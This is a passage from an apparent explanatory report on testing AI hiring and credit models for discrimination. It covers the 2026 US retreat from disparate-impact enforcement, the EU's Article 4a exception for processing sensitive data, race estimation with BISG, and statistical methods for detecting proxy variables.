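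The critics have a stronger case on employment than on credit. In 1991 Congress explicitly wrote disparate impact into Title VII, including the employer's burden of proving that a challenged practice is job-related and necessary. As American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes, neither an agency nor the president can repeal an act of Congress. The Supreme Court could still accept the constitutional objection to the statute, but an opinion from the executive branch cannot settle that question, and rejected applicants can still sue.

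The EEOC has not finished withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review article. The EEOC has since sent the rescission to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December. Until one does, opponents have little to challenge in court. Other agencies also adopted the guidelines, and the EEOC acknowledges in its summary of the plan that those agencies' use of them would not change. OPM, the government's personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, citing the June opinion.

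The guidelines' record-keeping duties are being handled separately, and employers still have to meet them for now. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of these duties in June, without change, until 30 June 2029. A separate EEOC proposal would abolish them.

On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the annual reports in which large companies broke down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex, NPR reported. Investigators used these reports to decide which employers to look at first. The commission can still subpoena the figures in an investigation, so a company that stops collecting them could lack data it needs for its own defence.

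If the EEOC repeals the guidelines, employers will also lose an accepted method for showing that a selection test relates to the job. They will still be liable for discrimination, because Title VII never gave the EEOC power to write binding rules about what counts as discrimination, and so the liability did not come from the guidelines. An employer whose hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.6 will still have to justify the model if an applicant sues, but with less official guidance on how to do so.

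### The FTC and the states pull apart

On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims in any context. The vote was 2–0, and the FTC also agreed to loosen some obligations in earlier settlements with two car-dealer groups and one individual. It will continue to pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

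The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* makes a broader case than the CFPB's. The FTC argues that because nearly every policy affects some groups differently, disparate-impact theory lets officials choose whom to accuse, and a company's only reliable defence is to balance its outcomes by race. The statement also calls the four-fifths rule suspect and criticises inferring people's race from their surnames and addresses.

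Most selection criteria produce some difference between groups, as the FTC says, but a difference alone does not make a criterion unlawful, because a company can justify it. How much discretion officials have depends on how demanding that justification is in practice, and the FTC argues that it offers companies little protection. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, criticizes the FTC's position and defends disparate impact as a key tool against policies that are neutral on their face and discriminatory in effect. A claim that requires proof of intent is of little use against a model whose developers never thought about the group it harms, as was usual in the practitioner studies described earlier.

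On 17 September the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact is constitutional and still enforceable under federal and state law, and accuse the federal government of misrepresenting it. They also name data collection as one way for companies to make sure their practices are fair, which is nearly the opposite of the EEOC chair's advice. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it is a sign that the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are likely to keep examining the approval rates of companies that operate there.

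### A lender rereads its approval

A hypothetical lender offers mortgages and personal loans in 12 states, including Massachusetts and Illinois. In January 2026, its legal and compliance staff approved a new credit model and a small programme of loans for women starting businesses. In August, after the Regulation B rule and the FTC's announcement, a manager asks whether the lender still needs to do everything the approval required.

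| January approval | Federal credit law in August | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sex and marital status may not be model inputs | Unchanged | ECOA, and the Fair Housing Act for race and sex in mortgages |
| Age may raise an older applicant's score but never lower it | Unchanged | ECOA |
| Test approval rates every quarter by race, sex and age, because of the effects test | Regulation B no longer recognises the effects test | The Fair Housing Act for race and sex in mortgages, and state laws that cover effects |
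| Replace a neutral input if a less harmful one predicts as well | A violation only if the lender chose or applied the input in order to favour or disadvantage a group | As in the row above |
| Reserve some business loans for women | A for-profit lender may not use sex to decide who qualifies | The new federal prohibition |

The last row, where the new rule makes the law stricter, is easy to miss because most commentary on the rule concerned disparate impact. Before 21 July, Regulation B let a for-profit lender reserve a special programme for a group that would probably not get such credit, or would get it on worse terms, as long as the lender had a written plan. The CFPB has now banned the use of race, colour, national origin or sex to define that group. A lender that was allowed to run a programme on one of those grounds in January needs to change it in August.

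Suppose that in the latest quarterly test the model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants for both kinds of loan, an impact ratio of 0.70. For mortgages, the lender still has to be able to justify the gap. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has joined the other agencies in stepping back from disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, but private plaintiffs can still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

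For personal loans, the same ratio no longer violates ECOA on the CFPB's reading unless somebody intended it. Some of the 12 states may still prohibit it without intent. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state statutes. Counsel in each state would need to determine which of those statutes cover personal loans and which groups they protect. The lender has to run the test for mortgages anyway, so dropping it for personal loans would save very little.

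The quarterly test in the January approval covers race, sex and age, but the Fair Housing Act also protects disabled people and families with children. This omission predates all the 2026 changes, and a manager who reads the old approval only to see which duties have lapsed is unlikely to notice it.

The lender should also keep the January version on file. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so someone turned down in March 2026, under the old regulation, could sue in early 2031. Someone turned down in August could sue until August 2031, by which time a court or a later administration may have restored the effects test. But ECOA protects a lender that followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds the regulation invalid. That defence applies only to ECOA claims, not to a state attorney general's suit under state law or a mortgage applicant's suit under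 the Fair Housing Act.

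## How can a team test for an attribute it does not hold?

The hypothetical lender compared approval rates for white and Black applicants on both mortgages and personal loans. It knows the race of mortgage applicants because federal law requires it to ask. It is normally not allowed to ask personal loan applicants, so its 42% approval rate for Black applicants must be based on either data collected under a narrow legal exception or an estimate of which applicants are Black.

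Many teams have no data on at least one attribute on their sensitive list. The law may forbid asking about it, the form may never have included the question, or a vendor may build the model without access to its client's customer data. The attribute should stay on the list, marked as untested, while the team looks for another way to measure it. Otherwise the list will shrink to the attributes the team already has data on.

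### What US companies may ask

A US company's industry largely determines whether it holds data on race or sex. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) compared employment, credit and health care, and found few generally accepted principles about when companies should collect such data to prevent discrimination.

The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' sex, race and ethnicity, along with details such as income, the property's location and the reason for any refusal. If an applicant prefers not to answer, the lender may judge from appearance and surname. For most other loans, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC, which insures and supervises US banks, lists a few exceptions, including a demand from a court or enforcement agency, a special-purpose credit programme and a self-test.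 Regulation B does not forbid asking about age, so a lender can test a credit card model for age bias more easily than for racial bias.

The ban dates from the 1970s, when lenders still required unmarried women to find a male cosigner and regulators feared that recording applicants' race would make discrimination easier. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, twice considered letting lenders collect the data voluntarily. Supporters pointed to mortgages, where compulsory collection had exposed biased decisions without causing the harm the Fed feared. Lenders objected to the cost and warned that the questions might discourage minority applicants. The Fed also expected voluntary data to be incomplete and hard to compare between lenders. Its final rule of 2003, *Equal Credit Opportunity*, kept the ban and added the exception for self-tests.

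Mortgage lending is useful evidence because mortgage lenders were required to ask for demographic data. Lending to minority and lower-income communities rose significantly in the 1992 data, two years after the requirement took effect. But Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that the published figures may only have documented a change that was already under way.

The lender could use the self-test exception to ask personal-loan applicants their race for a few months. It would have to tell them that it wanted the answer for monitoring.

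In employment, large companies have collected demographic data for decades, and the record-keeping duties in the Uniform Guidelines still apply. But part of the system that Bogen and colleagues described no longer exists. Rules under a 1965 executive order required federal contractors to collect demographic data on applicants and employees. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Labor Department's contractor compliance office, OFCCP, rescinded those rules effective 26 October 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

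Federal contractors also used a standard form, CC-305, to invite applicants and employees to say whether they had a disability. Goldstein (2026), in *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, reports that OFCCP retired the form from 21 September. In OFCCP's view, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers from asking applicants about disability at all. The law firm Proskauer says contractors who keep collecting the data voluntarily should make sure they comply with the ADA, while another firm, Seyfarth (2026), advises contractors to stop unless they have a separate purpose that complies. Contractors still have to invite protected veterans to identify themselves, so their next hiring dataset may have a column for veterans but none for disability.

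In health care, the law leaves more of the decision to companies. Some collect or estimate patients' race even though no law requires it, because they believe they have a moral duty to reduce large differences in health between groups. Technology companies such as job boards, rental sites and software vendors rarely get clear guidance. Many of the largest do not collect or infer certain attributes, although their products affect who gets work and housing.

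### What practitioners have to work with

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. All worked on detecting bias or knew the policies or laws on demographic data. Thirty-four came from for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States.

Almost all participants described access to demographic data as a major barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had gender and age, and often tested for bias on them. Outside employment, health care and some financial services, few participants had direct access to data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a product manager at a social media company. Availability may be another reason why sex and age appear on so many lists of sensitive features.

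Legal and privacy teams often relied on ideas from the GDPR, even in companies based in the United States. Few participants thought the GDPR ruled out collecting special category data, but many said their companies avoided the risk. Reviewers also applied the principle that a company should not collect more data than it needs. A fairness team may therefore be unable to show that it needs data on race until it has found a racial gap, which it can't look for without the data.

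Companies were also reluctant to infer people's race. Some privacy laws give people a right to see the data a company holds about them, and it was unclear whether this included guesses. If it did, a company might have to tell customers that it had been guessing their race. Some companies did collect racial data for user studies, but with informed consent, payment and strict legal review.

Andrus and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and sought people with relevant experience, so the interviews don't measure how common these problems are. Companies without anyone working on fairness may hold even less data they could use for testing. The interviews also predate the EU's 2026 rule change, which gives European teams that a lawyer had previously turned down reason to ask again.

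### The EU's exception for detecting bias

Explicit consent lifts the GDPR's ban on processing special category data, but job applicants may feel unable to refuse, which makes their consent doubtful. Another exception covers processing that a law permits because of a substantial public interest. The EU's AI Act used this exception in Article 10(5), which allowed providers, who develop AI systems, to process special category data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring and credit scoring.

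The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this provision with a broader one, Article 4a. The European Parliament voted for it in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The final text is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator.

Providers of high-risk systems keep their permission, which now extends to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. These additional organisations may use it only for biases that are likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. If a bank buys a credit model from a vendor, the new exception covers both, whereas the old one covered only the vendor, even though the bank had the customers.

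In every case the processing must be strictly necessary. EU data protection authorities recommended this standard in January, according to the National Law Review (2026). Negotiators then restored it in their provisional agreement, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. Article 4a also sets six conditions.

| Condition | What it means for a fairness test |
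|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The team has to consider these alternatives first |
| Limits on re-use, and strong security such as pseudonymisation | Nobody may use the ethnicity column for marketing |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised testers may open the records |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | The company may not pass the records to a client or vendor |
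| Deletion once the team has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first | The bias history can keep the ratios but not the individual records |
| A written explanation of why the processing was strictly necessary | The team can draft it when it adopts its sensitive list |

The fourth condition makes outside audits difficult. Article 4a does not define "other parties", so a company should take legal advice before letting an external auditor open the records. The fifth condition complicates regular monitoring, because a team that deletes the data after one repair may have to collect it again for the next test.

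Article 4a permits testing but does not require it, and a company still needs a source for the data. The AI Act's separate duty to examine data for bias applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. According to the regulation's preamble, providers should be able to rely on the Article 4a exception earlier so that they can prepare.

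A separate set of amendments, to the GDPR itself, is still under negotiation. The European Commission has proposed that developing or operating AI could count as a legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data (Digital Watch, *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*). The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October (*Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). Final negotiations can't begin until the Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

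The Council's text would allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with safeguards. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in its statement *AI* (2026) that the text would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking people. That dispute is mainly about the data that companies use to build and run AI. A team testing for bias can already rely on Article 4a, but not on a draft amendment to the GDPR.

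### Asking people, or asking somebody who already knows

People are usually the best source for their own religion or ethnic origin. Where the law allows, a team can ask them directly, make answering voluntary, explain why it is asking, and keep the answers away from the people who make decisions.

If a team surveys applicants to learn the attribute, the timing of the survey can distort the result. Suppose a company selects 40 of 200 disabled applicants and 240 of 800 others, an impact ratio of 0.67. It surveys everyone after announcing the results, and 60% of the selected disabled applicants reply, but only 30% of the rejected ones do. The company therefore hears from 24 successful and 48 unsuccessful disabled applicants, an apparent selection rate of 33%. If non-disabled applicants reply at the same rate whether or not they were selected, their apparent selection rate stays at 30%. The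 measured ratio is then 1.11, and disabled applicants appear to be selected more often than others.

If the company asks people for the attribute when they apply, the decision can't affect who answers. But applicants who expect discrimination may still leave the question blank, and they may be the ones the model treats worst. The company can at least compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't. A large gap suggests that those who answered don't represent all applicants.

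A team can also involve an organisation that already holds the attribute. In 2007, at the direction of Congress, the Federal Reserve combined demographic data from the Social Security Administration with a large national sample of credit records. Bogen and colleagues call this one of the few robust public studies of credit scores and discrimination in the United States, but it took a lot of government time and money.

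A company could make a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. It would send its decisions to the third party under coded identifiers, and the third party would match them to people's attributes and return only a table of selection rates. The third party would have to leave out very small groups, because if a branch had only one disabled applicant, the table would reveal that person's result. The third party would also have to stop the company from requesting two tables that differed by a single person. Andrus and colleagues note that researchers have proposed cryptographic methods for this kind of work. But in the EU the third party would need its own legal basis for processing the data, and Article 4a's restriction on access would remain an obstacle.

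### Estimating race from surname and address

If a US team can neither ask people their race nor match records, it can estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Geocoding means finding which census area contains an address. BISG needs two sets of public figures: the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to racial group $r$, written $P(r \mid s)$, and the share of group $r$'s whole population that lives in area $g$, written $P(g \mid r)$.

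By the rules of conditional probability,

$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r,s)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

BISG assumes that within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, so $P(g \mid r,s) = P(g \mid r)$. The denominator is the same for every group, which leaves

$$P(r \mid s,g) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r).$$

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1 and 60% to group 2. The applicant's area contains 0.0004 of all members of group 1 and 0.0001 of all members of group 2. The two products are

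$$0.4 \times 0.0004 = 0.00016 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 0.0001 = 0.00006.$$

Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.73 for group 1 and 0.27 for group 2. The surname alone made group 2 more likely, but members of group 1 are four times as likely as members of group 2 to live in this area, so the combined estimate favors group 1.

$P(g \mid r)$ is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area, not the share of the area's residents who belong to the group. The latter already reflects the group's national size, and so does the surname figure, so multiplying them would count that size twice.

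The assumption about surnames can also fail, for example when people from one region share surnames and settle in the same neighbourhoods. Surnames are less informative about people who take the name of a spouse from another group. Bogen and colleagues warn that the method could become less accurate as housing and marriage patterns change.

In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The agencies had no record of which borrowers belonged to minority groups, so the CFPB used BISG to decide who should get a share of the $80 million settlement. Some white borrowers received cheques by mistake, which is unavoidable when an agency pays individuals on the basis of probabilities. If it paid 100 people who each had a 73% chance of belonging to an overcharged group, it would expect about 27 mistakes.

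### How errors distort the measured gap

Errors about individuals don't always cancel out in an overall impact ratio, so the measured gap can be too small or too large.

Suppose two groups of equal size live in a city. Seventy percent of group A live in the north and 30% in the south, and the reverse is true of group B. The team knows only where each applicant lives. It can label every northerner A and every southerner B, or it can count each northerner as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and each southerner as 0.3 of an A and 0.7 of a B. The table compares the results for two models.

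| How the model approves applicants | True impact ratio | Ratio from labels | Ratio from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% in the north and 40% in the south, whatever their group | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 60% of group A and 40% of group B, wherever they live | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

For the first model, labels exaggerate the gap because they count the whole difference between north and south as a difference between the groups, although each group lives in both places. Weights give the right answer because people in the same area have the same chance of approval. For the second model, both methods make the gap look smaller than it is because they mix up people whom the model treats differently. A team using the four-fifths rule would get a false alarm from labels on the first model and a false pass from either method on the second.

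More data of the same kind won't solve this. The second model approves 54% of northerners and 46% of southerners, because each area contains both groups. A model that used only location could produce the same two figures, but its true ratio would be 0.94 instead of 0.67. The team can't tell the two models apart from area and approval rates alone.

If a team knew the true group of a modest sample of applicants, it could check whether people from the same area but different groups have different approval rates. An estimate of group based only on area cannot show this difference. Adding surnames to the estimate reduces this problem but does not remove it. A team should therefore record the estimation method along with the ratio of approval rates, so that readers don't mistake an estimate for a measurement.

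### Consent and misclassification

People who leave a question about race blank may not expect the company to guess the answer. If the company stores its guess, other departments may use it, or it may leak. Even a correct calculation can put someone in a category that doesn't fit them. Bogen and colleagues point out that the rigid legal categories do not accommodate non-binary people or people who belong to several groups.

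Still, a company that neither asks for a sensitive attribute nor estimates it may never discover that it is rejecting a group unfairly. Whether finding unfair treatment justifies the intrusion on privacy depends on what the company does with the estimates. Computing probabilities, using them as weights in one table and then deleting them intrudes much less than storing a racial label in each customer's file. It is also safer to use estimates to find a gap between groups than to decide how to treat an individual.

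Estimating is harder to justify for disability, religion or sexual orientation. BISG works because census figures link race to surnames and addresses, but no comparable data exists for most disabilities. Inferring a disability from purchases or browsing would be more intrusive and probably less accurate. Estimating also doesn't avoid the EU's rules on special category data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the same protection as a direct statement of it.

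### Methods that do without the attribute

Some researchers try to reduce unfairness without identifying the groups. One approach is to try to find clusters of similar records where the model makes many mistakes and give those records more weight in training. However, these clusters may have nothing to do with ethnicity or disability and may just contain unusual or badly recorded cases.

A more general approach is to protect every group above a certain size. Suppose a model makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the team wants to protect any group that makes up at least 20% of applicants. In the worst case, a group of 200 people could contain all 150 mistakes, an error rate of 75%. Training can then aim to reduce this worst-case figure. More formally, if $\ell$ is the loss (the penalty for errors on a record) and $\alpha$ is the minimum share, the method looks for the model $\theta$ that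 minimises

$$\max_{G:\,P(G)\ge\alpha} E\big[\ell(\theta) \mid G\big],$$

where $G$ can be any group with at least that share.

The guarantee holds, but it can be too loose to help a particular group. Suppose the 150 mistakes were spread evenly, so that an ethnic minority of 200 people had an error rate of 15%. The new model makes 120 mistakes, which lowers the worst-case figure from 75% to 60%. If all 120 fall on that minority, its error rate rises from 15% to 60%, even though the method has achieved its goal. These methods also usually target errors rather than selection rates, so a model that accurately reproduces biased decisions can score well.

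Researchers can check whether such a method works by hiding the sensitive column during training and using it afterwards to measure the gap between groups. This is a valid test of the method on that dataset, but a company with no such column can't repeat it on its own applicants. The company can train a model without the attribute, but it needs some information about ethnicity to find out whether the gap between ethnic groups has narrowed.

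A fairly small sample may be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 60% and 48%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs to know the attribute for about 270 people in each group. If one group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample would have to include about 5,400 people. The team could use a smaller sample by inviting more members of that group, provided the law allows it to ask people which group they belong to.

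## How are proxy variables found?

Once a team knows the sensitive feature for at least a sample of people, it can look for the columns that reveal that feature. The team can ask experts to read the list of columns, test each column separately, try to predict the sensitive feature from all the columns together, or measure how the columns affect a model's predictions. The methods later in this list need more data and computation, but they find proxies that the earlier ones miss.

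### Reading the list of columns

US lenders usually start with expert judgement. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on fair lending. Reviewers look for protected characteristics and obvious proxies, and ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Many institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned from models.

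Reviewers can sometimes recognise a proxy without any data on people's groups, for instance if they know that a sports club belongs to a religious community. But they can't tell how strong a proxy is, and nobody can read thousands of columns carefully. Lenders therefore also run statistical checks, although regulators have never given them a standard measure or threshold.

Model builders know the columns best, but they may not be allowed to run these checks. At many lenders, they have no access to demographic data, so a separate team does the testing. One lender gives its model builders an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information.

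### Testing one column at a time

The simplest statistical check compares the sensitive feature with one other column. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Adult census data, which has a column recording each person's relationship to the householder.

| Relationship | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
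| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |

Women make up 33% of the 48,842 records. If relationship had nothing to do with sex, we would expect about 6,536 of the 19,716 husbands to be women. The chi-squared statistic, which Dodwell and colleagues use in SIFT, adds up such discrepancies over all the cells:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}},$$

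where $O_{ij}$ is the observed count in row $i$ and column $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the count we would expect if the two features were unrelated. Here it comes to about 20,400. The statistic grows with the number of records, so Cramér's V rescales it to run from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible):

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of records and the table has $r$ rows and $c$ columns. For relationship and sex, V is 0.65.

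Mutual information measures how much knowing one feature reduces our uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;A) = \sum_{x,a} P(x,a)\,\log\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)\,P(a)}.$$

Mutual information is 0 if two features are unrelated. Weerts and colleagues report 0.271 for relationship and sex, the highest value for any column they tested. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but they seem to have used natural logarithms, which would make the maximum for sex in this dataset 0.635. Relationship therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex, which makes it a much stronger proxy than it would appear on a scale from 0 to 1.

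### Significance depends on the number of records

A statistically significant association can be weak. Suppose a team tests 50 yes-or-no columns against sex, using the threshold from SIFT's marketing example, 0.01 divided by the number of columns. The team then flags any column with a chi-squared statistic above about 13.8, or equivalently a V above $\sqrt{13.8/n}$.

| Records | Smallest V that the test flags |
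|---|---|
| 500 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.053 |
| 48,842 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 |

If men and women are equally numerous, a column that applies to 50.9% of men and 49.1% of women has a V of 0.018. With 48,842 records, the test would flag this column, although it is almost useless for guessing anyone's sex. With 500 records, the test would usually miss a column that applies to 57% of men and 43% of women. A team that drops every flagged column will therefore drop too many from a large dataset and too few from a small one. The team would do better to set a limit on V itself and use the significance test only to check that a high V isn't due to chance.

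### Rare values that reveal a group

V and mutual information are averages over everybody, so they can be low even when one value of a column strongly predicts the sensitive feature. Suppose 1% of applicants attended a particular language school, and 92% of them belong to an ethnic group that makes up 20% of all applicants. V is only 0.18, because the column gives almost no information about the ethnicity of the other 99%. But a model could still give lower scores to everyone who attended the school.

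Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes looking at the highest share of group members in any value or range of a column. The test flags the column if that share reaches

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of all records and $B$ is how many times as common the value must be among members as among non-members. With $B = 19$, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the records and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for the smaller group, because the value would have to be 614 times as common among its members.

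In the Adult data, Sharma found that being Asian or Pacific Islander has higher mutual information with being from the United States than with being from China, India or Vietnam. Yet the test flagged the three Asian countries as the revealing values. The test can also produce false alarms, because the highest of many shares may be high by chance, especially in small groups. For example, all 23 people from Laos are Asian or Pacific Islanders, but 23 records are weak evidence. Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of the share's confidence interval with the threshold.

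The team still has to choose $B$, and the method tests columns only one at a time. It also can't show whether address is a proxy for race if the team estimated race from addresses. Sharma works for the lending platform Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

### Proxies made of several columns

Two columns can reveal a sensitive feature together even if neither reveals anything alone. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $A$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The two columns together determine $A$ exactly, but given only one of them, $A$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each column therefore has a V and a mutual information of 0 with $A$, and collecting more records won't change this.

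Weerts and colleagues discuss a similar UK case, *James v Eastleigh*, in which a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. It's hard to infer a person's sex from their pension status or age alone. But if you know that someone is 62, you can infer their sex from their pension status.

More often, a strong proxy consists of many weak ones, as with browsing history. For example, two groups of equal size might differ on 50 independent features, each present in 55% of one group and 45% of the other, which gives each feature a V of 0.1. With 500 records, the significance test would probably flag only three or four of these features, and dropping them would leave nearly all the information about group membership in the data.

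We can see how much the 50 features reveal together by counting how many each person has. The average is 27.5 in the first group and 22.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 in each. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the first group will have the higher count about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

This probability is the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Reaching 0.84 requires knowing the true rates of 55% and 45%. A classifier that had to estimate them from a few hundred records would do slightly worse.

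Testing combinations of columns directly soon becomes impractical. Fifty columns make 1,225 pairs and over two million sets of five, and with so many tests some combinations will look like proxies by chance.

### Predicting the sensitive feature from everything else

A team can avoid listing combinations by training a classifier to predict the sensitive feature from all the other columns. The team then measures the classifier's AUC on records held out from training, since a flexible classifier can memorise its training records.

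Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, did this for eight combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. They also tested whether strong proxies make biased labels more harmful. In the training data, they changed positive labels to negative for members of the disadvantaged group, then trained models without the sensitive column. They left the test data unchanged and measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model found. The table shows this gap before any changes and after they changed all of the group's positive labels.

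| Dataset and sensitive feature | AUC for the sensitive feature | Gap with original labels | Gap with changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Communities and Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (US census), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

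The gaps caused by biased labels were large when group membership could be predicted from the other columns, and small otherwise. A model that can't distinguish the groups applies what it learns from the biased labels to everyone. In the Folktables data, for instance, the model also found fewer of the actual positives in the advantaged group. In Adult, removing the columns most correlated with sex weakened the effect, which is further evidence that proxies were responsible.

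A low AUC shows only that this classifier couldn't predict the group. A logistic regression would score 0.5 on the coin-flip example, because it adds up the columns' separate effects and neither column predicts the group on its own. A decision tree that splits on both columns would score 1. Ceccon and colleagues used a logistic regression for COMPAS, so the 0.69 may understate how much the columns reveal about race. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for this check as for the real predictions, so that the check can find any relationship the deployed model could use.

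### From revealing a group to producing a gap

A high AUC shows that a model could infer people's groups, but the model may not use that information. Weerts and colleagues call the ability to infer groups "proxy capacity" and the use of that information "proxy use". They argue that under EU law, a claimant alleging direct discrimination through a proxy would have to show both.

The difference is easiest to see in a model that computes a score as a weighted sum of its columns, $\hat{Y} = \sum_i \beta_i X_i$. The gap between two groups' average scores is then $\sum_i \beta_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the groups' averages in column $i$. Suppose a lender's model has three columns.

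| Column | Men | Women | Weight in points | Contribution to men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys women's clothing | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Years in current job | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Works part-time | 10% | 40% | −10 | 3 |

The clothing column has a V of 0.8 and is by far the best guide to a customer's sex, but the model gives it zero weight, so it has no effect on the score. The whole nine-point gap comes from the other two columns. A team that looked only for strong associations would remove the clothing column and leave the gap unchanged. Retraining on new data could still give the column a weight, so it may not be safe in the next model.

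Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, combine both requirements in one search. They look at every component of a weighted-sum model, meaning any $P = \sum_i \alpha_i\beta_i X_i$ with each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1. A component counts as a proxy if its squared correlation with the sensitive feature and its influence on the score both exceed chosen limits. Influence is $\mathrm{Var}(P)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})$, the variance of the component divided by the variance of the whole score.

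Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 columns. They left out the columns that measured race directly, and used the difference between the Black and white shares of each community's population as the sensitive feature. The column most strongly associated with this feature had a squared correlation with it of 0.73. A component made from 58 columns reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34, so joint proxies occur in real data too. The model's predictions were also more strongly associated with the sensitive feature than the actual crime rates were, with a squared correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.48.

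But influence alone can be misleading. Another component varied 14.5 times as much as the model's whole output, but other parts of the formula cancelled out most of that variation.

For models that aren't simple sums, a team can change one column for one applicant, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the decision changes. This is harder with joint proxies, because the team has to know which columns to change together. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022) proposes a formal fairness test for credit models that also identifies which variables are responsible when a model fails.

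### An information-theoretic score for each column

*Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) gives each column one score for accuracy and another for discrimination. Both scores use the label $Y$ instead of a model's predictions, so a team can calculate them before training one.

For a set of columns $X_S$, the accuracy coefficient is

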